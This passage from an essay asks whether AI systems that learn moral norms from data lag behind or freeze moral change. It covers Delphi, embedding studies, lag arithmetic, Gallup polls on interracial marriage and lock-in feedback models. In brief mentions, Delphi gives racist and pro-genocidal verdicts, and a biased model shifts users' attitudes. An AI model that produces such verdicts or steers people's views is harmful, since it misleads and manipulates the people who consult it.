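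Talat and colleagues accused Delphi's makers of confusing description with prescription and rejected averaging moral opinions altogether. They recalled the Victorian scientist Francis Galton's study of a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close to the true weight. They argued that moral questions, unlike the ox's weight, have no single answer that anyone can check, so treating moral opinions like those guesses is a category error. In some parts of Europe, they noted, most people are prejudiced against Roma people, and a model trained on crowdsourced opinions could inherit that prejudice. A later version of the critique, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), added that such a model can only mimic the people who supplied its data, at the time they supplied it.

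Jiang and colleagues answered with a similar analogy. Many people's guesses about the number of marbles in a jar average out close to the truth, they wrote, so many moral judgments might also converge on objective moral truths, if these exist. If they don't, people may still construct a morality from common judgments. Jiang and colleagues took no position on which view is correct. They also rejected the complaint that Delphi's sources contradict one another, since moral philosophers routinely begin with conflicting intuitions and try to reconcile them.

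The reply about conflicting sources is sound, but the marbles analogy works only if people err in different directions. If the jar has a false bottom, everyone guesses too high, and more guesses will not help. The people who judged situations for Delphi's sources were also rather alike. Talat and colleagues report that, where information about them is available, they were overwhelmingly white and American.

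The category error that Talat and colleagues allege is less clear than they suggest. A question can have a correct answer that no instrument can check. They hold that discrimination against Roma people is unethical whatever the majority thinks, and this view is easier to defend if there is a correct answer about whether such discrimination is unethical. Their better argument is that people change one another's minds in debate by giving reasons, which a count of existing opinions leaves out.

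In practice, Jiang and colleagues did not treat common opinion as the final standard. They tested Delphi with statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, each about a particular group of people. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements phrased as facts about the present world, but with only 0.19% of those phrased as what *should* be the case. For groups defined by social and economic status, the figures were 6.1% and 1.2%. They acknowledged that the Declaration's ban on slavery excludes the opinions of anyone who supports slavery. They also endorsed the philosopher John Rawls's view that moral theory has to "work from both ends", testing principles against common judgments but also using principles to correct those judgments. They thereby concede much of premise 4, because this view allows a principle of equality to overrule a majority.

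They were also cautious about how people used the model. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the public site gained a disclaimer within days of its release, after visitors had easily drawn out racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. But a warning has limited effect when many users want advice. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that millions of people already use AI systems' output to help them make decisions.

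Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models, and concluded that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments of carefully selected scenarios. If white southerners had supplied the answers for such a test in 1850, a model would have scored lower for condemning slavery.

### What a later judgment presupposes

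Nearly everyone now condemns slavery, but the objector can't support premise 4 by arguing only that "everybody knows slavery was wrong." That argument uses today's majority opinion to reject an earlier one. The objector needs a reason to trust the later judgment that doesn't depend on how many people share it.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever any society thinks. On this view, slavery was wrong in 1800, and a machine that called it acceptable was mistaken, just as it would be if it gave the wrong distance to the Moon. Realists still have to explain why people today are better placed to see the truth. They can point out that fewer people now profit from slavery, that people have read the accounts of the formerly enslaved, and that scientists have discredited the racial theories used to defend it. The later date alone is not enough, because later judgments can be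 worse. Southern states, for example, introduced many of their segregation laws in the 1880s and 1890s, after a period in which federal law had moved towards equality.

Relativists hold that moral standards belong to particular societies or groups. If they are right, a machine in Virginia in 1800 might have reported the local standard correctly, and the historical objection would show only that Virginia's standard differed from ours. Relativism is the most serious philosophical challenge to premise 4 because it treats a group's approval as part of what makes a practice acceptable in that group, not just as evidence that it is acceptable.

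Past approval of slavery is only a limited challenge to relativism. A relativist still has to decide whose approval counts, and enslaved people were part of Virginia's society too. A society's practices may also violate its own principles, as critics of slavery argued by quoting the Declaration of Independence. And relativists can condemn slavery by their own standards without claiming that slaveholders shared them. But relativism makes it hard to say that a reformer who rejects even a society's deepest principles is right before anyone else agrees. Some relativists accept that result, while many critics consider it a reason to reject the theory.

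In *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999), the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argued that moral beliefs improve when people gain a deeper grasp of concepts they already have, such as justice. On this account, moral progress does not require entirely new values. An abolitionist could use "cruel" and "unjust" in the same sense as their neighbours and show that the words applied to the treatment of enslaved people. Reformers could argue with their contemporaries because they shared these concepts.

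In a 1994 article, Moody-Adams also doubted that people in slaveholding societies were unable to know better. She thought many of them showed "affected ignorance", choosing not to know what they could and should have known. Mill was more lenient because he thought it took rare genius and courage to reject a belief that everyone else of the time held.

If Moody-Adams is right, the training data for a machine in 1800 would have contained the concepts needed to criticise slavery as well as the common defence of it. A counting rule could not use those concepts. A language model might extend what it had learned about cruelty from one case to another, but talkie's unequal judgments of particular groups suggest that having the concept is not enough. Moody-Adams's account also leaves room for dispute about which understanding of a moral concept is deeper, since slavery's defenders also appealed to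 justice, usually as property rights.

### Wrongs that nobody has recognised yet

The philosopher Evan Williams argued in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that present societies are probably committing serious, large-scale wrongs without recognising them. His first argument is inductive. Almost every past society did so, usually with a clear conscience, and it would be surprising if ours were an exception. His second argument is that a society can go wrong in many ways. It can be mistaken about which beings matter morally, what harms them and what others owe them, and it has to avoid every serious mistake to avoid catastrophe.

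Even if each serious moral mistake is unlikely, the chance of making at least one may be high. If there were 20 independent ways to go badly wrong, each with a 5% probability, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. These numbers are invented, and real moral mistakes are unlikely to be independent, which could raise the chance of avoiding them all. Another possible reply to the inductive argument is that people are now freer to criticise common practices and more of those affected can vote. That is a reason to expect fewer such wrongs, but not none, because some of those affected, such as future generations and animals, still cannot object.

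Williams's argument matters for norms learned from typical behaviour because it undermines the assumption that common practice was a bad guide in 1800 but has since become a reliable one. The argument applies to philosophers' principles as well as to majority opinion, and it doesn't show which current practices are wrong.

The treatment of farmed animals may be a common practice that is later judged wrong, though people disagree about whether it is wrong at all. Most people eat meat, and many of them would be horrified if someone treated a dog as farms treat pigs. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models follow this custom. They built a benchmark of 1,003 items about speciesism, or discrimination based on species. The models reliably recognised speciesist statements but rarely condemned them. In longer texts, they often rationalised harm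 to farmed animals but refused to do so for animals that people do not usually farm.

The models' answers differed from average human opinion. On a standard questionnaire they expressed slightly less speciesism than human participants, but when they had to choose, they more often saved one human over several animals. They also showed no preference between a human and an animal described as having equal mental capacities, so concern for mental capacity may explain some of their choices. But it poorly explains the difference between farmed and other animals, since pigs are not obviously less intelligent than dogs.

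## The reply that norms shift in the data, and how far a learner lags

Defenders of the method can reply that the historical objection assumes a system learns its norms only once, and that designers can let it keep learning. When people change their minds about a practice, they write about it differently, vote differently and eventually behave differently. These changes enter the data, so a system that keeps learning will change along with its society, and its designers don't have to know in advance which common practice is mistaken. A fixed list of rules doesn't correct itself this way. People in authority also lag behind their society. A judge of 65 may have settled most of their moral views forty years ago, and a system trained on last year's text could well be more current than the judge.

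The reply works only if moral change leaves traces that a machine can detect, and if the machine's output reflects them soon enough.

### Traces in two centuries of print

Much of the evidence for such traces comes from word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a long list of numbers, which a program adjusts until words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. "Fork" ends up close to "knife" and far from "sky". Researchers can train separate embeddings on the books of each decade, then align them to see how the contexts in which a word appears have changed.

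Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, used embeddings of this kind for every decade from the 1800s to the 1990s, drawn from a Google Books collection of about 850 billion words. They took lists of words that psychologists had sorted into virtues and vices, found the centre of each list, and calculated which centre a word was closer to in each decade. "Slavery" started near the border between virtue and vice and moved towards vice over the two centuries, with a drop around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War. "Democracy" moved towards virtue. Both trends were statistically significant. When the researchers held back each listed word in turn and used the method to classify it, 90% of the classifications for the 1990s were correct.

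The method measures association, which is a rough guide to judgment. Its scores stayed close to even odds, so "slavery" drifted rather than flipped from approval to condemnation. By the 1990s the kind of vice most closely associated with "slavery" was subversion, meaning disrespect for authority, perhaps because books often discuss slavery alongside rebellion. Subversion is an odd description of what is wrong with slavery. A learner that relied on such associations would have picked up that "slavery" had become a bad word, but not who had done wrong.

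In *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment*, Leach, Kitchin and Sutton (2023) studied 84 words for relatives, allies, strangers, marginalised groups, animals and natural features. For each decade from the 1830s to the 1990s, they measured how much closer each word lay to terms such as "compassion" and "sympathy" than to terms such as "apathy" and "neglect". The scores rose over time, with a standardised slope of 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.18). They rose faster for words for marginalised groups, such as "pauper" and "disabled", than for words for family and allies. The trend remained after the researchers allowed for a general increase in cheerful language, and a smaller set of words showed a similar trend in fiction and in a separate collection of American texts.

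Leach and colleagues call these trends quite modest, and the differences between groups were much larger than the changes over time. Their animal words include "chicken", "cow" and "pig". Industrial farming spread during the same period, so a learner that read books and one that watched farms could have moved in opposite directions on the treatment of animals.

A newer method comes closer to what people think. In *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues started from experiments in which people see a word and report what comes to mind, such as "unhealthy" or "bad" for "smoking". They trained a model to predict these responses from text, then applied it to more than 20,000 concepts in American writing since the 1850s. Its estimates correlated at about 0.67 with scores based on responses people gave between 2011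 and 2018. The researchers also tried to separate moral associations from words that merely appear together, since "cigarettes" can appear beside "law" and "regulation" before anyone thinks smoking is wrong. The early estimates can't be checked in the same way, because nobody collected word associations in the 1850s. The researchers also warn that editorial policy and genre affect what reaches print.

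### Models trained on one decade's novels

Embeddings show that the traces exist. Whether a language model's output follows them is a further question, which Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, tested with a collection called BookPAGE. It contains 593 popular novels, mostly bestsellers, from 1950 to 2019. The researchers took three existing models and trained a separate copy of each on the novels of each decade. They then gave every copy unfinished sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", collected 50 completions per sentence, and had GPT-4 classify the people described. These are some of the results for the largest model, Llama 3 70B:

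| Completion | 1950s | 1980s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive is a woman | 8% | 4% | 12% | 22% |
| A woman is engaged to a woman | 2% | 0% | 10% | 12% |
| The mathematician is Black | 28% | 22% | 14% | 6% |
| The person defacing a monument is Muslim | 22% | 36% | 38% | 48% |

Each of the 50 completions is worth two percentage points, so the rise in female chief executives from 8% to 22% is a rise from 4 answers to 11. The increase from 4% to 12% between the 1980s and 1990s, which the researchers connect with third-wave feminism, is a difference of 4 answers. The long-run changes are more convincing than the decade-to-decade ones, especially since the researchers report similar trends in all three models.

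The experiment supports the reply in one respect. All the copies of the model began with the same modern training, and a few dozen novels were enough to make their output differ. New text can therefore change a model that has already learned from a great deal of older text. But the completions show who appears in which role, so they reflect a descriptive norm more than an injunctive one. A novelist can write about a male chief executive while thinking that more women should have the job.

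### How far an average trails

How late a learner's verdict will be depends on how it weighs old data against new. Suppose that approval of some practice changes at a steady rate of r percentage points a year, so that approval at time t is x(t) = x₀ + rt. A learner that gives equal weight to each of the last W years computes the average

(1/W) ∫ x(s) ds, from s = t − W to s = t,

which equals x₀ + r(t − W/2), or x(t − W/2). Its estimate is what approval was W/2 years ago. A learner with a 20-year window thus trails by ten years.

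If the learner instead averages everything since records began at time 0, the same calculation gives x(t/2). The learner then lags by half the elapsed time, so the lag grows by six months every year. If a society takes 40 years from the first record to reach a majority, the learner's average reaches a majority after 80 years.

A third design weights a record of age u in proportion to e^(−u/τ), so older records count for less. The time constant τ is the age at which a record counts for about 37% as much as a new one. Once the learner has run for several times τ, its estimate is x(t − τ), so it lags by τ years.

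In all three designs, the lag equals the average age of the data, and this holds for any weighting as long as the norm changes steadily. The lag does not depend on the rate of change r, but a faster change produces a larger error. With a ten-year lag, the estimate is 10 points behind if the norm moves one point a year and 30 points behind if it moves three.

This also shows why a model trained on two centuries of text need not lag current norms by a century. People produce far more text than they used to. If the volume doubles every ten years and the learner weights every page equally, the average age of a page is about 14 years, even if the archive goes back centuries.

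Whether observers can see a norm shifting also depends on how the learner turns its estimate into a verdict. Suppose approval rises from 10% to 45%. If the learner uses frequency matching, anyone who sampled its answers could see the change. If it uses a majority rule, the lag in years is the same, but its verdict doesn't change until the estimate passes half.

### Approval of interracial marriage

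Real norms don't change at a steady rate. The share of American adults who approved of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%*. The full series, in Gallup's *race relations*, has 16 polls of national adults. Approval was 20% in 1968, 36% in 1978, 43% in 1983, 48% in both 1991 and 1994, 64% in early 1997 and 65% in 2002. Gallup changed the question's wording twice in the early decades, so small differences between the polls from that period mean little.

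Approval of interracial marriage first exceeded half in the poll of early 1997. Drawing straight lines between polls puts the crossing at about the start of 1995, nearly 28 years after the Supreme Court struck down the remaining bans in *Loving v. Virginia* in June 1967. A year after the decision, 73% of adults disapproved. The Hill's *Americans approval of interracial marriage hits all time high of 94 percent* describes approval as rising to 20% after the ruling, but the series has no poll between 1958 and 1968, so much of that rise may have come before the ruling.

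Now suppose that a learner receives the same amount of data each year, that the data reflect opinion exactly, and that its verdict is "acceptable" once average approval passes 50%. Calculating from the same straight lines gives these dates:

| What the learner averages | Verdict changes | Years after public opinion | Years after *Loving* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current opinion only | Start of 1995 | 0 | 28 |
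| The last 5 years | Mid-1996 | 1.4 | 29 |
| Fading memory, time constant 10 years | Mid-2000 | 5.4 | 33 |
| The last 20 years | Late 2000 | 5.7 | 33 |
| Everything since 1958 | Around the start of 2020 | 25 | 53 |

The 20-year learner trails by less than the ten years the formula predicts because approval rose only from 43% to 48% between 1983 and 1994. That gave the learner's average time to catch up, and the jump to 64% then took both past 50% within a few years. The result also depends on what counts as a majority. If the learner ignores people with no opinion and compares approval with disapproval, approval overtakes disapproval in about 1987 among the public and in early 1997 in the learner's 20-year average. That stretch of the series is closer to a straight line, and the lag is about nine and a half years.

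The learner's choice of signal matters even more. According to Gallup, fewer than 1% of American marriages were between a Black and a white spouse when approval of such marriages had reached a record high. A learner that counted marriages would have found these couples rare both in 1958 and decades later, whatever people thought of them. One that followed the law would have changed its verdict in 1967, long before the public did. One that polled only Black Americans would have approved by 1968, when 56% of them did, while white approval did not pass 50% until the mid-1990s.

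People can disapprove of interracial marriage without wanting the state to forbid it, so the polls don't show how many Americans would have kept the bans. But judges who deferred to the 20-year learner on whether such marriages were acceptable would have waited until late 2000 to strike down the bans. A lag measured from the date of majority approval leaves out most of the delay for the couples.

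### How old the norms in current models are

No one seems to have measured a language model's lag on a moral question in this way, but researchers have measured it for facts. In *Set the Clock* (2024), Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues wrote roughly 20,000 questions whose answers had changed repeatedly since 2000. Llama 2's training text ran up to September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019. A little further training improved its score for 2022 by up to 62%, which shows that it had often learned the newer answers too, but the older ones had outweighed them.

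More recent results suggest a shorter lag. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) estimated the current year implied by how models complete sentences. For 13 models that had only been pretrained, the estimate was on average within ten months of the end of the training text. Neither result transfers directly to norms. An old article naming a head of state becomes plainly wrong after an election, but nothing marks an old novel's assumptions about marriage as out of date.

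Later training probably shortens the lag on moral questions, because people today rate the model's answers. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared models with the last three rounds of the World Values Survey on 75 questions. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the latest round best, and the researchers suggest that feedback from present-day raters is one reason. But they asked the models to estimate what percentage of people would choose each answer, and a model can describe current opinion accurately and still give an older verdict when asked what is right.

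These results support the reply. A modern language model seems to trail current opinion by no more than a few years, at least in the countries whose opinions it matches well.

### What has to happen for the verdict to change

All the lags so far apply only to a system that is still learning. Once training stops, the average age of its data rises by a year every year. Language models are normally in this situation, because they don't change between their cutoff date and the next release (*LLMLagBench*, 2025). Someone who always uses the newest model may face a gap of only months, but a hospital robot or a benefits office may run the same model for a decade.

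Infrequent retraining can turn a small lag into a large one. Suppose engineers had retrained the 20-year learner at the start of each decade. In January 2000, average approval of interracial marriage over the previous 20 years was about 49%, so the new version would still have disapproved. The 2010 version would have been the first to approve, 15 years after public opinion changed and more than 40 years after *Loving*.

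Developers often let a model search for recent information, which helps with news but helps less with assumptions that the model uses without looking anything up. Telling the model the date is not enough either. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried instructions, further training and direct edits to the models' internal numbers, but none of these reliably changed both the year a model gave when asked and the year implied by the rest of its output.

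Instead of being retrained, a system could learn norms while people use it. *Reading the Room* (2026) describes language models that infer a community's norms by observing which behaviour its members sanction. In principle, this works for any norms, including ones unrelated to the training data, so a change in norms could reach the system within days. But like any learner that relies on sanctions, the system would learn from whoever is able to punish.

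This problem arises in law because courts often ask what a reasonable person would have done. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) reports that language models reproduce much of the pattern in ordinary people's answers. It also warns of a "democratic lag", in which a model represents past majorities, and asks whether a negligence case in 2025 should depend on a model trained before the pandemic. It recommends retraining models regularly for some uses and not using them on subjects where attitudes are changing quickly. The second recommendation is sensible but hard to follow, because a rapid change may not be visible beforehand. In the Gallup series, approval had been unchanged for three years in 1994, just before its fastest rise.

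### Following a change that others started

Even a learner with no lag changes its verdict only when its society does. Under a majority rule, it agrees with the larger group in every year before the change, including the years when reformers are trying to persuade people. In 1958, it would have given no support to the 4% who approved of interracial marriage. Unless designers add a way to extrapolate trends, or principles that can override the count, other people have to change the norm first. The system's late verdicts may also make the norm harder to change, depending on how much people act on them.

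Frequency matching softens this a little. A system that matched frequencies in 1958 would have approved in about one in 25 answers, so a few users would have seen the minority view. But it would only have repeated a view that some people already held, in proportion to how many held it.

A model trained mostly on one society's text may bring that society's norms to another, and in this way it could be ahead of the people who use it. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, matched opinion in the United States and Chile much better than opinion in Egypt and Myanmar. For a user in Egypt, its verdict might be one that Egyptians will adopt in 20 years, or one they will never adopt and have good reasons to reject. Counting opinions can't settle which. The model would be spreading a change that began elsewhere, and it would spread a mistaken norm just as easily.

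### When the norm gets worse

The lag formula also holds when r is negative. A learner that follows its society's improvements also follows its deteriorations, because the data contain no labels showing which changes are progress. Moral progress is change for the better by some stated standard, which a counting rule doesn't include.

Virginia, the setting of the original objection, is an example of this. In 1782 its legislature allowed owners to free enslaved people without special permission, and the free Black population grew from perhaps 2,000 to about 30,000 by 1810. Many political leaders of that generation called slavery an evil while continuing to hold slaves. The state then reversed course, and an 1806 law required newly freed people to leave Virginia within a year. In 1832, after Nat Turner's rebellion, the legislature debated gradual emancipation, rejected it and placed new restrictions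 on Black Virginians. In 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina told the Senate that slavery was "a positive good", a defence that became increasingly common among white southerners.

Engineers who retrained a system on Virginian publications every ten years from 1790 to 1850 would therefore probably have seen its endorsement of slavery grow firmer. Some of the change in print came from intimidation, since southern postmasters and mobs stopped abolitionist literature from reaching readers. Private opinion may have moved less than published opinion, but the published text would not have shown the difference. Regular retraining would have made the system a more faithful record of what people could safely print.

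The modern studies also contain possible signs of deterioration. In the BookPAGE results, the share of completions in which a Muslim defaces a monument rose from 22% for 1950s novels to 48% for 2010s novels. Madhusudan and colleagues link the increase in the 2000s to reactions to the September 11 attacks. That explanation is plausible for the later figures, but the share was already 36% for the 1980s and had risen and fallen before then. Xie and colleagues found that "jew" was among the ten nouns moving fastest towards moral significance between 1800 and 2000. Their method linked the word with degradation from the 1870s onwards, which could reflect growing antisemitism, writing that condemned antisemitism, or both.

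War shifts moral associations more systematically. Ramezani and colleagues found that the names of countries and other parties to a conflict had more negative moral associations in wartime than in peacetime, and that the losing side's were more negative than the winning side's. The differences were small, but a learner that kept up with the text would have come to view the losers more negatively, even though losing a war is not evidence of being in the wrong.

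When a norm is getting worse, a longer window helps because the learner keeps the better norm for longer. A learner with a 20-year window would have kept the doubts of the 1780s for roughly ten years longer than white Virginians did. If designers shorten the window so that the system adopts reforms sooner, it will also abandon them sooner when the norm gets worse again.

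## When a system that trails moral change would fix a norm in place

A learner whose verdicts trail public opinion by ten years does little harm if nobody acts on them. If people do act on them, the learner helps to produce the conduct and opinions that it will later learn from, and a delay could turn into something worse. The freezing argument, which holds that such a system could keep a bad norm in place, has five steps:

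1. Moral change begins with people who depart from the prevailing norm.
2. A system that learns norms from frequency classes their departures as unacceptable.
3. Its verdicts influence what people do and say.
4. What people do and say becomes the data for later versions of the system.
5. Departures therefore become rarer, and the norm persists.

Step 5 doesn't follow from the other four alone. Reformers influence people too, and the norm persists only if the system's influence outweighs theirs.

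### People who depart from the norm

Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society should allow "different experiments of living", as long as they don't injure others, so that everyone can see how unusual ways of life work in practice. He accepted that customs are some evidence of what earlier generations learned from experience. But their experience may have been too narrow, they may have misread it, or the custom may not suit a particular person. Mill thought better practices started with a few people, without whom human life would become "a stagnant pool".

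He also thought that very few people's experiments would improve on established practice. A defender of frequency-learned norms could reasonably reply that if most departures from custom are mistakes, a system that discourages all of them will usually be right. However, nobody can reliably identify the exceptions before someone has tried them. A system that prevented 99 foolish experiments and one that would have ended a great injustice would do serious harm despite being right 99% of the time.

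The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson develops Mill's idea using the history of abolition. In Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a podcast transcript, she argues that debate did little to correct American slaveholders, many of whom sincerely believed that enslaved people were better off than wage workers in the North. People's actions were better evidence of who was better off, since enslaved people kept escaping to the North and free workers did not go south and ask to be enslaved. Anderson treats every escape, broken tool and unauthorised absence as a declaration that the person did not accept the rules. A system that learned norms from southern punishments would have classed nearly all these acts as wrong.

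In Britain, the campaign against slavery began with few people. Isolated writers had attacked it since at least the 1570s, but according to the Open University, organised and principled criticism began only with John Woolman and his fellow Quakers in the eighteenth century. The historian Christopher Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, describes a group that formed in the late 1780s to persuade the authorities to abolish the slave trade. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) recounts what followed: petitions from all over the country, a boycott of slave-grown sugar, a conservative backlash during the French Revolution, and then abolition of the trade in 1807 and of slavery in 1833. Thomas Clarkson, one of the organisers, estimated that 300,000 people had given up sugar in the early 1790s. That was about 3% of the population, so a learner that accepted a practice only when a larger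 share of people followed it would have classed the boycott as unacceptable.

The campaign also changed the minds of people who had seen nothing wrong with slavery. John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", was deeply religious while he captained a slave ship. University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, which summarises a lecture by Anderson, notes that he came to look back on the trade with horror only after abolitionists began to challenge it seriously. His moral view changed in response to the movement, much as a learner's verdict depends on its data.

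Anderson's account also gives practical trials an important role. Sauer (2023), in *Mechanisms of Moral Evolution*, cites her estimate that about 95% of the world's population once worked under some form of involuntary servitude, including serfdom, debt bondage and indenture. Many people therefore doubted that a society could survive on free labour. Sauer describes sugar production in the West Indies as an experiment that showed it could, since observers could compare free Jamaicans with enslaved Cubans.

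This example is weaker than it looks. Jamaica's workers became fully free only in 1838, so the comparison can't explain why Parliament abolished slavery in 1833. Jamaican sugar output also fell steeply after emancipation, and many British observers concluded that the experiment had failed. Anderson (2014) makes a different and better-supported point in *The Quest for Free Labor*. Freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States contested the terms of their work, and the resulting labour systems gave them more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have.

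One country's abolition movement is a narrow basis for a general theory. Anderson thinks the people a rule oppresses have to take part in resisting it, but animals and young children have gained legal protection without organising. Sauer adds that change can also come from dissatisfied elites. Neither point refutes the claim that somebody has to break the norm first. The Supreme Court struck down the bans on interracial marriage in 1967, nearly 30 years before Gallup first found majority approval of such marriages. Even then, the case arose because Mildred and Richard Loving had broken Virginia's law by living there as a married couple.

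How much harm a system could do by fixing a norm in place depends on whether someone else would have brought about the change anyway. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Brown argued that no enduring campaign against slavery had existed anywhere before the British one, which suggests that abolition was not inevitable. If so, a system that weakened a small group of campaigners in the 1780s could have prolonged slavery by generations. It would have done much less harm if economic change would have ended slavery regardless.

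### From verdicts back to data

Whether a frequency learner classes departures from a norm as unacceptable depends on what it counts. A system that counts acts would have classed the sugar boycott as unacceptable because so few people joined it. One that counts opinions, as Delphi does, might have classed slavery as acceptable, but also giving up sugar or signing a petition, because many people who tolerated slavery didn't mind if their neighbours gave up sugar. Such a system would still have favoured the old norm, but it would not have discouraged every form of dissent.

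Some experimental evidence suggests that a system's output can change people's views. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites a study in which people wrote about a debated question with a language model set to favour one side. The model shifted both the arguments they wrote and the attitudes they reported afterwards. Opportunities for influence are common. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* cites an analysis in which about 1.9% of ChatGPT messages sought personal advice or help with decisions about other people. Users sent roughly 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so that share amounts to nearly 50 million a day.

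But people can be influenced to act differently without changing their convictions. Participants in the experiments by Deutchman and colleagues took commonness as a sign that other people approved, but hardly changed their own moral view. A system's verdict might similarly convince reformers that everyone else disagrees, without changing what they themselves believe. They might then keep quiet, and their silence would enter the data as agreement.

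Machine-written text also enters the data directly. Liapis and Panagopoulos report estimates that language models had helped write at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and roughly 14% of the text of United Nations press releases by late that year. They point out that this text can affect people without any retraining, since people read and reuse it. When developers do train models indiscriminately on other models' output, rare material, such as an unpopular moral view, disappears first. Developers can avoid this by adding the machine-written text to human text instead of replacing the human text.

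### A model of the feedback

A small model, offered only as an illustration, shows when this feedback would stop a norm from changing. Let x be the share of people who hold the old norm, and d the share of those holders who abandon it in each period. Let g(x) be the share of the system's answers that favour the old norm. The system's pull, a, is the fraction of the gap between x and g(x) that people close in each period. The share in the next period is then

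x′ = x + a(g(x) − x) − dx.

The system has no lag, because it learns the current value of x at the start of every period.

Under frequency matching, g(x) = x, so the middle term is zero and the old norm declines exactly as it would without the system. Under majority amplification at its extreme, g(x) = 1 as long as x is above one half. The share then tends towards a/(a + d), which is above one half whenever a is greater than d. With invented values of 95% for the initial share and 0.02 for d, the results are:

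| Pull (a) | Old norm loses its majority | Share it tends towards while in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | After 32 periods | 0% |
| 0.01 | After 43 periods | 33% |
| 0.015 | After 56 periods | 43% |
| 0.019 | After 91 periods | 49% |
| 0.05 | Never | 71% |

A weak pull delays the change, and the delay grows rapidly as a approaches d. Once the old norm has lost its majority, the system pulls towards the new norm and speeds up the rest of the change. With a = 0.01, the old norm loses its majority after 43 periods and its share falls to 10% after 96, compared with 112 without any system.

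"Never" in the table means as long as a stays at 0.05. If people stopped using the system after the old norm's share had settled at 71%, the norm would lose its majority 18 periods later. The model therefore produces permanent lock-in only if we also assume that nobody can reduce the pull.

Partial amplification is much less dangerous. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, for example, a language model has g(x) = x²/(x² + (1 − x)²). With a = 0.05, the old norm loses its majority after about 52 periods. Keeping that majority indefinitely would require a pull nearly five times as large as d. How a system presents a divided society can therefore matter as much as how many people listen to it.

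People often change their minds after meeting someone who already has, so the assumption that they abandon the old norm at a constant rate is too simple. Suppose the share of holders who abandon it in each period is b(1 − x), which rises with the share of dissenters. Under majority amplification, a small dissenting group grows only if b is greater than a, and it becomes a majority only if b is more than twice a. If b is smaller than a, the group shrinks towards zero instead of settling at 29%. In this version of the model, a system can do the most damage when there are still few dissenters.

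No one has measured any of these parameters for a real moral norm. The model also leaves out organised campaigns, which can raise d suddenly, and punishment, which can lower it.

### The Lock-in Hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied a related feedback loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, using a mathematical model, simulations and records of real conversations. They hypothesise that language models learn beliefs from people, repeat them back with added authority, and then learn from the people they have influenced, until the whole group settles on a false belief.

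In the mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making independent, noisy measurements and also consults the AI, which combines everyone's current beliefs. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence although it already contains their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. The AI then learns from those overconfident beliefs and returns them to people.

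Qiu and colleagues proved that everyone's estimate converges on the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and that the probability of this is zero if the product is greater than 1. With 100 people and one AI, weights λ₁ and λ₂ just above 0.1 are enough to cause lock-in. This happens because new measurements accumulate steadily while the recycled evidence grows exponentially, so errors in the early measurements eventually outweigh everything people observe later.

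The low threshold depends on how the AI weights users in a large group. If the AI took an average, giving each of its N − 1 users a weight of 1/(N − 1), lock-in would require λ₂ to be greater than 1, meaning users would have to trust the AI's belief more than their own. The result also concerns a quantity with a true value and a group that settles on an early error. It supports the claim that feedback can make people ignore new evidence, but doesn't show that they will settle on the old majority's belief.

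In the simulations, GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions taken from the Reddit forum Change My View. It also played an authority that read all the opinions, combined them into one statement and sent that back to the simulated people. On each of four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, the 100 simulated people converged on a view near one end of the scale.

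In the simulation about the legacy of the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began evenly balanced, averaging about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ended around 0.9. An initial majority can't explain that result, so the model's own leanings may have decided which side won. The researchers also set how much the simulated people trusted the authority and gave them no new evidence from outside, whereas real users have friends, newspapers and experiences that the AI does not control.

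The real conversations came from WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 through a public website over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the diversity of the concepts people mentioned, focusing on the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They expected diversity to fall over time, and the trend to turn downwards whenever a newly trained version of a model replaced an old one.

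The results support the hypothesis only in part:

- Over the year, the diversity of value-related concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users.
- The trend turned downwards at all three version changes for which there were data. On some other measures of diversity, the evidence for one of the GPT-3.5 Turbo changes was weak or pointed the other way.
- Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested that version changes reduced diversity, but only two of these effects were statistically significant.

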